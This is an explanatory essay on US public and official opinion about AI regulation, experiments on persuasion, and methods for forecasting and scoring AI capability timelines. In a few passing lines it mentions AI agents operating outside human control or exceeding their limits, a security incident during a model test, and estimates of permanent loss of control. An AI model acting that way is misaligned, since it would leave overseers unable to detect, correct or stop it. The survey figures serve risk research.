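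The institute also calls partisan differences "negligible", and 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported the off switch. With only about 339 Republicans in the sample, that five-point gap has a margin of error of roughly seven points. Other polls found much wider gaps. Labow reported that 76% of Democrats but 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. Perhaps Republicans are willing to accept a precaution even against a danger they think is smaller.

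Tests of messages that favour data centres have similar problems. The Rainey Center told voters that President Trump had announced a pledge requiring technology companies to build their own power plants "so that local residents' electricity prices are not affected", and 56% supported it. The question assumes that the pledge works. It also names Trump, so the gap between Republicans (65%) and Democrats (46%) may partly reflect what people think of him.

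The AI Policy Institute's survey can't show how much voters would give up for safety rules, or whether their support would last through a few months of hostile advertising. It also doesn't measure how much AI matters to them compared with other issues. It found that 74% expect AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect that without ranking AI high among their own priorities.

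### What officials believe

Officials act on what they believe about voters as well as what they believe about AI. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that 6% of the senior congressional staff it surveyed in April named AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to midterm voters, while 93% named inflation. These answers were consistent with the polls on which issues voters considered important, but they soon became outdated. By late August, candidates in both parties were increasingly running advertisements against data centres, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

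The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners about AI (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). Of these, 87% work or have worked for the US government. The team sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for the survey, which took 30 to 50 minutes.

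Of these respondents, 72% ranked misuse of AI by adversaries among the top three threats, and 96% said a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Although 87% put that probability at 10% or more, only a quarter gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050. Many evidently think people could lose control of an AI system without a catastrophe following.

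These percentages describe the 111 respondents and can't be assumed to hold for national security officials in general. A larger sample reduces random error but not bias from who chooses to take part, although the foreword says the sample size was designed to avoid bias "in either direction". According to the methods chapter, the sample may contain too many people who consider AI important. Over 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Every respondent saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour options near the top.

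In one of the main findings, 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe "at or above" the level they found acceptable. That includes anyone who accepts a 1% risk and expects exactly 1%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues later write that most respondents think the risk already exceeds their threshold, which doesn't follow from this figure. The results were published in September, but the survey closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI published its account of a security incident during a test of its models, the first of several such disclosures that summer.

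The survey is still useful to someone preparing to brief people like its respondents. They hardly need persuading that humans should control nuclear weapons, but they are less sure whether operators could detect and stop an AI agent that exceeded its limits. 48% said this depended entirely on implementation, and 26% thought it difficult or impossible, so they would be more likely to learn something new from evidence about detection.

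### Testing what changes minds

A poll can show that people who worry about jobs also worry about AI, but not that talking about jobs would make anyone more worried about AI. Testing that takes an experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to groups, give one group an irrelevant message and each of the others a different message about AI, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the messages caused the difference. Many of these experiments ask the questions immediately, so they don't show whether the effect lasts.

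Deep canvassing, in which canvassers have long, non-judgmental conversations with voters, has had unusually thorough tests. In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2019) invited 217,600 registered voters to an apparently unrelated online survey. They randomly assigned the 7,870 who completed it to one of three conversations. In the full version, canvassers asked for people's views on unauthorised immigrants, exchanged personal stories with them, and then made arguments. The short version had the arguments but not the stories, and the placebo was a one-minute conversation about something else. Canvassers reached 2,374 people, and the researchers surveyed them again after about a week, a month, and three to six months.

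The full conversation worked, but the arguments alone had no detectable effect. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. It includes Broockman and Kalla's earlier study, *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), and two later experiments on the same subject.

| Subject | What canvassers used | Effect on everyone reached | Effect on those who began the conversation |
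|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people (2016) | Stories, video and arguments | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Immigrants | Stories and arguments | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Immigrants | Arguments only | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Transgender people | Stories, video and arguments | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people | Video and arguments | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, by phone | Stories and arguments | 0.04 | 0.08 |

An effect of 0.08 would move an average person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 53rd percentile. In the immigration experiment, the average share of inclusive policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. So for a typical policy, canvassers gained about one strong supporter for every 25 people who came to the door. They reached only 30% of the people assigned to them. The effect was small for the amount of work involved, but it lasted for months. The replications are reassuring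 because an earlier canvassing paper with similar findings, by Michael LaCour and Donald Green, was retracted, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

It isn't clear how well these results carry over to AI. Kalla and Broockman chose subjects on which people have strong, hostile views, while most Americans already say they want AI regulated. Opinions about AI may be easier to shift because fewer people have made up their minds, but they may also shift back more easily. The experiments also measured attitudes, whereas AI campaigners mostly need people to give the issue a higher priority. Still, it seems relevant that a good argument, delivered in person by a motivated canvasser, had no measurable effect by itself.

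Seismic's 2025 report *On the Razor's Edge* is about reaching people through concerns they already have. Its approach, "issue bundling", starts with a concern such as job losses or mental health and brings up catastrophic risk only later. The campaigns against data centres are a real example, and they show how easy it is to choose the wrong concern. Most public debate was about electricity prices, but the Salata Institute (2026) at Harvard found that support for a nearby data centre depended more on whether people thought it would make their community a better or worse place to live.

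Bundling could also recruit people to a different cause. Someone who objects to a data centre because of the noise may be satisfied once the company builds it elsewhere. Researchers could test for this by giving one group a message about jobs followed by one about losing control of AI, a second group only the message about control, and a third an unrelated message. A month later, they would ask everyone to name the most important problem before asking about AI. If the first group cared more about jobs than the second but no more about control, bundling would have failed at its purpose. The AI Policy Institute ran some randomised comparisons in June, but these tested the wording of policy questions, not whether a message had a lasting effect.

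### From support to votes

Suppose an aide to Senator Cantwell wants Republican votes for compulsory testing. The AI Policy Institute found that 72% of Republicans support testing before release, which the aide can use to reassure a Republican senator that voting for the bill is unlikely to offend most of the party's voters. The finding doesn't show that voting against the bill would hurt the senator politically. A poll in the senator's state would be more persuasive, especially if it described the bill's penalties and gave the best argument against them. The aide could also use a message test to decide which argument to lead with.

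The midterms show that people's views on AI policy don't always decide their votes. According to CBS News, most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Voters who care about AI may also not know which party to choose. Labow reported that 23% trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

A less prominent issue is more likely to decide a race when voters can't choose between the candidates by party. The Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* describes a county race near Festus, Missouri, with no Democrat on the ballot, won by a candidate who had criticised how officials communicated about a $6 billion data centre. It also credits data centres with deciding the Democratic primary for governor of Kansas, where Cindy Holscher beat the more centrist Ethan Corson. But Kansas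 Republicans nominated Ty Masterson, whose position was similar to Corson's, so the issue didn't decide both primaries.

Researchers can estimate how much a position affects votes by showing people pairs of invented candidates whose party, economic policy and AI policy vary at random. Suppose candidates who back compulsory AI testing win 51% of these contests and those who oppose it win 49%. Backing testing rather than opposing it then raises a candidate's vote share by only about two points, even if 71% of the same people say they support testing. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the experiment tells every respondent where the candidates stand on AI, and many actual voters would never find out.

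## Forecasting which AI systems will exist, and when

If Congress passes a law on AI testing in 2027, it will mostly apply to models that nobody has built yet. Its drafters have to guess what those models will be able to do, even if they don't write the guess down. AI forecasters make such guesses explicit so that others can check them later.

### Writing the question

A usable forecasting question specifies an event, a date, the source that will be used to settle it, and the meaning of any vague term. Without these details, as in "Will AI replace programmers soon?", nobody can check the answer. An example of a usable question is "By 31 December 2027, will METR publish a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours for a publicly available model?" METR tests AI models, and a model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

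The source used to settle a forecasting question often causes the most trouble. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has limited capacity and may skip some releases. In mid-2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The answer to the question above could therefore be "no" even if a company had released a model that good. A source can also stop producing clear measurements. When about a dozen METR employees forecast the best time horizon at the end of 2026, they gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours. A good question therefore includes a fallback, such as a second evaluator or three named judges, and specifies what happens if the tasks change.

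"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is the vague term that causes the most confusion. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, compares it to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for being inside the cloud, but once they reach it they can't say which step took them in. A piece in Nature has argued that current AI counts as AGI, and Ord, who sets the bar higher, agrees that this is debatable. Forecasters therefore replace the term with a test. "Automation" also needs a test, because machines may be able to do a job years before employers let them.

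A forecast of when an AI system will exist should give a set of probabilities, because a single year hides too much of the uncertainty. Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In a forecast from earlier this year, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI as good as top experts at nearly all mental work was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he left a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. A minister who heard only "2030" would probably have planned for its arrival between 2029 and 2031. Reporting the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles takes one more line and avoids that mistake.

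### Extrapolating a measured trend

The simplest method is to find something that people have measured repeatedly, fit a line, and extend it to the level in question. METR's time horizon is the measure that AI forecasters use most. To produce it, METR pays skilled professionals to do software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. (For some tasks it has only an expert's estimate.) An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

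P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which P is one half. The 80% horizon is shorter. If b were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under 7 hours. Both figures measure how long the tasks take a person, not how long an AI can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

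Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the best public models at up to 27 hours. To estimate when a model will reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, first count the doublings:

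log₂(160/27) ≈ 2.6

If each doubling takes 3.6 months, 2.6 doublings will take about 9 months, until late August 2027. If each takes seven months, they will take 18 months, until May 2028. The sample question asked about the end of 2027, so the answer is "yes" at the faster rate and "no" at the slower one. Someone who thinks the faster rate has a 75% chance of continuing might start at 75% and subtract something for the possibility that METR doesn't publish a figure in time.

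The doubling time depends on the period used to estimate it. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. The November figure is about 110 days. Because the estimate has fallen with each newer period, the recent rate deserves more weight. However, a short period includes fewer models, so one unusual release can shift the result.

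Errors in the starting point matter less than one might expect, because if 27 hours is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by only one doubling time. The estimates can be very imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. A main author of the original paper, writing for METR (2026), admitted to having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The doubling time appears more stable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, although counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

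A change of task set is more serious, because results from before and after it are not directly comparable. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the trend became steeper. Partly for that reason, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward their forecasts for automated coding in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, with Kokotajlo's moving from late 2029 to mid-2028. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its analysis had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. November's 27-hour figure comes from still newer and harder tasks. Early this year, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra described a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The November figure looks close to that median, but Cotra was forecasting results on the old set, on which METR considers anything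 above 16 hours unreliable.

The 50% criterion limits what anyone can conclude about useful work. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who can't tell in advance which group a task is in has to check everything. Some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more, and METR can't measure that. The METR author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than the whole January set contains.

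The tasks also have answers that a program can check, which makes them the kind that companies can most easily train models to do. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A month-long horizon on checkable tasks therefore wouldn't show that a model could run a month-long research project, which involves choosing the question and working with others. Horizons also differ across subjects. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, but were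 growing about as fast.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar criticism using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons inferred from the models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios may be too high, because Naam converted a general capability index into time horizons and because real work may include tasks that nobody could complete. Still, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so even at the fast rate, models would need 18 months to do in ordinary work what their benchmark scores suggest they can do now. Naam thinks the gap is widening.

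Reading a straight line on the chart as steady progress also assumes that each doubling is an equal step, which may be false. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps as the Celsius scale does. If so, "AI is improving exponentially" is a statement about a particular chart. The extrapolation to 160 hours can still hold, because it is a forecast about that chart, but the chart can't show when AI will be "twice as capable".

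### Modelling the inputs

Forecasters can extrapolate a trend without knowing why it should continue. Some instead estimate how much computing power, algorithmic progress and research labour a capability requires, and when developers will meet those requirements.

The classic example is Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, written for the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra used rough comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by age 30. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history might have performed about 10⁴¹. Cotra put most weight on estimates between these two figures, then projected chip prices, algorithmic progress and spending to estimate when somebody could afford the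 training run. The median estimate was around 2050. Two years later, Cotra moved it to about 2040.

The framework's weakness is the size of its range, whose two extremes differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. If training compute grew fourfold every year, the rate that Heim and Koessler estimated, developers would need 28 years to get from one to the other. The date therefore depends largely on which comparison the forecaster finds convincing, and there is little evidence for choosing among them. *Powerful Predictions*, a blog post about who uses AI forecasts, counts this framework among the field's foundations, along with a later model by Tom Davidson. Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research by automating parts of it, and the faster progress leads to more automation.

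The AI Futures Project's model also includes that loop. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first version of the model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much computing power and algorithmic progress it would take to reach this milestone. But nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. In April, Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon will come faster than the last. The METR author mentioned above noted that changing this setting alone could move the Automated Coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2050.

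Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses how much AI speeds up programmers. A simplified version of the second fits in one line:

months to go = D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is today's speed-up, U is the speed-up an Automated Coder would provide, and D is the number of months in which the extra speed (u − 1) doubles. In August, Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for D. With these values, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which is log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. They take 21 months and end in May 2028.

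Most of the uncertainty is in today's speed-up. A METR study found a speed-up between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an internal survey, but people may well overestimate how much a tool helps them. The formula gives May 2029 if the speed-up is 1.2 instead of 2, and spring 2030 if it is 1.04.

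In the full model, the August median forecasts were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, whose 90th percentile was 2070. These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows. The three ways of setting the requirement gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging, but this agreement is only weak support because all three feed into the same model and depend on the same people's judgement about its other settings.

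Three months later, those forecasters changed their forecasts substantially. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. All of them now think an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

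The new forecast uses several methods, including simple extrapolations that mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But outsiders can't check its largest single source. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR did see that evidence, so its estimate deserves considerable weight. The estimate's range is still wide, and under the model, a speed-up of 1.3 was much more likely than 1.7.

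### Asking experts

Surveys collect judgements from people who know things that no single model includes. They need a clear question, a defined group of respondents and a way to combine the answers, usually the median. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of this kind, with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

That survey also shows how wording affects answers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but it didn't reach 50% for machines being able to fully automate every occupation until 2116. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first. Perhaps "occupation" made people think of particular workers whom they couldn't imagine a machine replacing. Respondents also gave later dates when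 asked for the probability by a given year than when asked for the year that matched a given probability. The forecasts were also unstable over time. The 2047 date had been 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel tries to improve on one-off surveys by surveying the same people repeatedly, mostly about things it can check. It began in 2025 with over 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI company staff. It also has 60 superforecasters (people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public.

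The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median date was 2050, and the middle half of the conditional forecast ran from 2039 to 2065. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would misstate the result. The median expert also expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, compared with 2028 for the median superforecaster and 2037 for the median member of the public.

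In 2025 the institute misdescribed one of the panel's forecasts. It had asked experts what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030 as the closest match to reality, but it reported their answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. Someone who is 99% sure that 23% of the panel will choose that scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 51% sure, and neither has stated a probability that progress will be rapid. The institute corrected its description after readers pointed out the error.

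People who work on AI safety expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders working on catastrophic risks, surveyed attendees. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than workers, whether or not anyone adopts it. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. For a 25% chance, the median was 2030.

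The organisers chose whom to invite, and some attendees declined to share their answers, so the 59 respondents weren't a random sample. One critic complained that the guest list favoured a particular cluster of views and covered perhaps 30% of serious thinking about AI risk. Selection also began before the invitations, because people who think AGI is a century away seldom make a career of preventing AI catastrophes. The survey shows what an influential group believes, which is useful to someone who wants to work with or persuade that group. But the narrow range of answers is weak evidence of how certain the rest of us should be.

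The definitions and the respondents both differ from survey to survey, as this comparison shows:

| Who answered | What has to happen | Median or combined date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AI can fully automate over 90% of 2025 roles | 2033 |
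| Expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Three authors of the AI Futures Model, August 2026 | A company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | November 2027 to January 2030 |

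The leaders' definition includes physical work, and several of them said this made their dates later. One would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. The expert panel's date is 17 years later than the leaders', even though its definition excludes physical work, which should make it easier to meet. The panel's definition is harder to meet in another way, because it has to hold for every occupation, but most of the gap probably comes from who answered.

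Expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting it, and people who forecast decades ahead get little feedback. Forecasts also go out of date quickly. The expert panel predicted that the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 3.4 hours, but METR had already reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

### Writing scenarios

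A scenario describes one possible future in detail, with dates. To write *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) covered a few months of the scenario at a time, each period following from the one before, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and started again. They drew on trends, war games, expert comments and experience at OpenAI. *AI 2027* has two endings. The first is a race between developers. They later added the second, in which development slows down, to also show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

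Writing a forecast as a sequence of events raises questions that a single median date does not. If an AI company automates its research in March, the writer has to decide what the government knows in April and what China does in May. Someone preparing for such events can then see which decisions would come up and who would make them.

The main weakness is that each added detail makes the whole story less likely, even though a vivid story tends to seem more likely than a vague one. If a scenario has ten important steps, and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The title also caused trouble, because 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for AGI, while their medians were somewhat later. They added a note to the website in November 2025 to explain this. Ord expects many people to treat the forecast as discredited if 2027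 passes quietly, because much of the press reported it as a firm prediction.

The best way to use *AI 2027* as a forecast is to pick out its dated, measurable claims and assign a probability to each. Its authors have compared some of these claims with what happened, as the next section discusses.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project present *AI 2040* as a recommendation and "*not* a prediction", so it has to be assessed differently from a forecast. In the story, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan also makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. If superintelligence arrives in 2031, that won't prove the plan wrong, because governments may have ignored it. A forecaster can instead ask experts for probabilities on the plan's conditional claims, such as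 whether inspectors could detect a secret AI project or whether both governments would have reason to keep to the agreement.

### From capability to impact

Most people who commission a forecast care about AI's effects on jobs, growth or safety, and predicting when a capability will arrive is only the first step towards predicting those effects. The system also has to be affordable and reliable enough for somebody to adopt it. Then organisations have to change how they work, and competitors, regulators and customers have to respond.

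In software, AI can speed up one task a lot while raising total output much less. Suppose a programmer spends 40% of the week writing code, and AI makes that part five times faster. The week's work now takes 60% + 8% = 68% of the time, so output rises by a factor of about 1.5. Even if writing code took no time at all, the factor would be less than 1.7. It falls further if somebody has to review the extra code. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human review offset the gains. For the same reason, doubling a model's time horizon doesn't double the amount of work it automates. The model may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways when it does need help.

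The bottleneck could also disappear suddenly if AI becomes good enough to do the reviewing. The 60% would then shrink as well, and years of modest effects would be a poor guide to what follows. People who agree about capabilities can therefore disagree about jobs. In its first surveys in 2025, the expert panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. It also expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued. In those forecasts, AI slows hiring considerably but doesn't cause mass unemployment. The leaders of several AI companies have predicted much worse.

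Forecasts of AI's impact are less reliable than forecasts of its capabilities. METR can run the same test on every new model, but each economy adopts AI only once, under laws and prices that keep changing. People also react to forecasts. If Congress passes a testing law because forecasters predicted a disaster, and no disaster follows, the forecast may have been wrong or the law may have worked. Errors also multiply. If an estimate of harm is the product of four numbers, and each could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 16 in either direction.

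A forecaster can check a prediction about jobs against an official statistic, such as the number of people employed as programmers in a given month, but no such statistic exists for catastrophic risk. The 59 safety leaders largely agreed about when AGI would come, but their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control by 2100 ran from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. Those with earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so a better date for AGI would have settled little of the disagreement. Several said they had interpreted "disempowerment" differently, and one put extinction alone below 10%.

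## Checking forecasts and deciding whether they are worth making

Nobody can score an estimate of extinction risk by 2100 in time to use the result. But forecasters have made hundreds of predictions about what AI would do by 2024, 2025 or 2026, and many of those can now be checked. It is harder to tell whether any of them led someone to a better decision. In 2026, people argued about whether forecasting deserved its funding.

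### Scoring a probability

Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score. For one yes-or-no question, it is:

score = (p − x)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for a set of questions is the average of the scores for each question. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25.

Suppose Asha and Ben forecast whether a bill will leave committee by June. Asha says 90% and Ben says 60%. Each forecast's score is its squared error, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the bill leaves committee by June, Asha scores 0.01 and Ben 0.16. If it doesn't, Asha scores 0.81 and Ben 0.36.

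Now suppose the true chance was 70%. Asha's expected score is then (0.7 × 0.01) + (0.3 × 0.81) = 0.25, no better than always saying 50%, and Ben's is 0.22. Ben is the better forecaster, but Asha has a 70% chance of getting the better score, because she does so whenever the bill gets out. Over ten unrelated questions like this one, she still has a 38% chance of the better average. It would take about 340 such questions for Ben's expected lead to reach twice its standard error, a common rough test for ruling out luck.

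More generally, if the true chance is q, a forecaster who says p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Exaggerating to look bold or hedging to look careful therefore worsens the expected score.

Chance also affects the results of real contests. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by 0.26 points a question on the contest's scale. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

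AI questions make this worse because they are few and closely related. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) noted in *ForecastBench* that small question sets give imprecise comparisons. And if models improve faster than someone expected, that person will miss on five benchmarks at once, which is closer to one mistake than to five. Answers also arrive slowly. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reviewed 111 questions from a set that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, and only 69 had a clear answer by June 2023.

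### Who was too slow, and about what

Over the last 18 months, AI improved faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18, but Todd thinks that anyone who corrected for this would have forecast well.

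In August 2025, Todd also predicted, as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but the best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd gives two reasons for the mistake. The first is that uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last led to forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The second is that the forecasts treated benchmark points as equal steps, when progress at low scores tends to multiply the score. After a rise from 2% to 4%, for example, a rise from 10% to 20% in a similar time is more likely than one from 10% to 12%.

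Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In December 2024, the median estimate from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million each, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first paper, reported a 60% chance for a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave it 7% by the end of 2027. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), leading human and AI forecasters this summer still put the chance for 2026 at only 5%. In September, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. This alone doesn't show that the forecasters were wrong, since events with a 5% chance do happen, but it fits the direction of their other errors.

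Todd's scoring is itself biased towards finding underestimates, because it took place in October and the forecasts were for the end of December. Any forecast that AI had already passed was certainly too low, but one that was too high couldn't be proved wrong for another two months. One possible overestimate is Todd's median of $225 billion for leading AI companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026. Still, the bias can't explain a gap as big as the one on FrontierMath.

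A tournament with a fixed list of questions avoids most of this problem. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts assigned them 24.6%. If all four are treated as yes-or-no questions, the groups' Brier scores are 0.82 and 0.58, both worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

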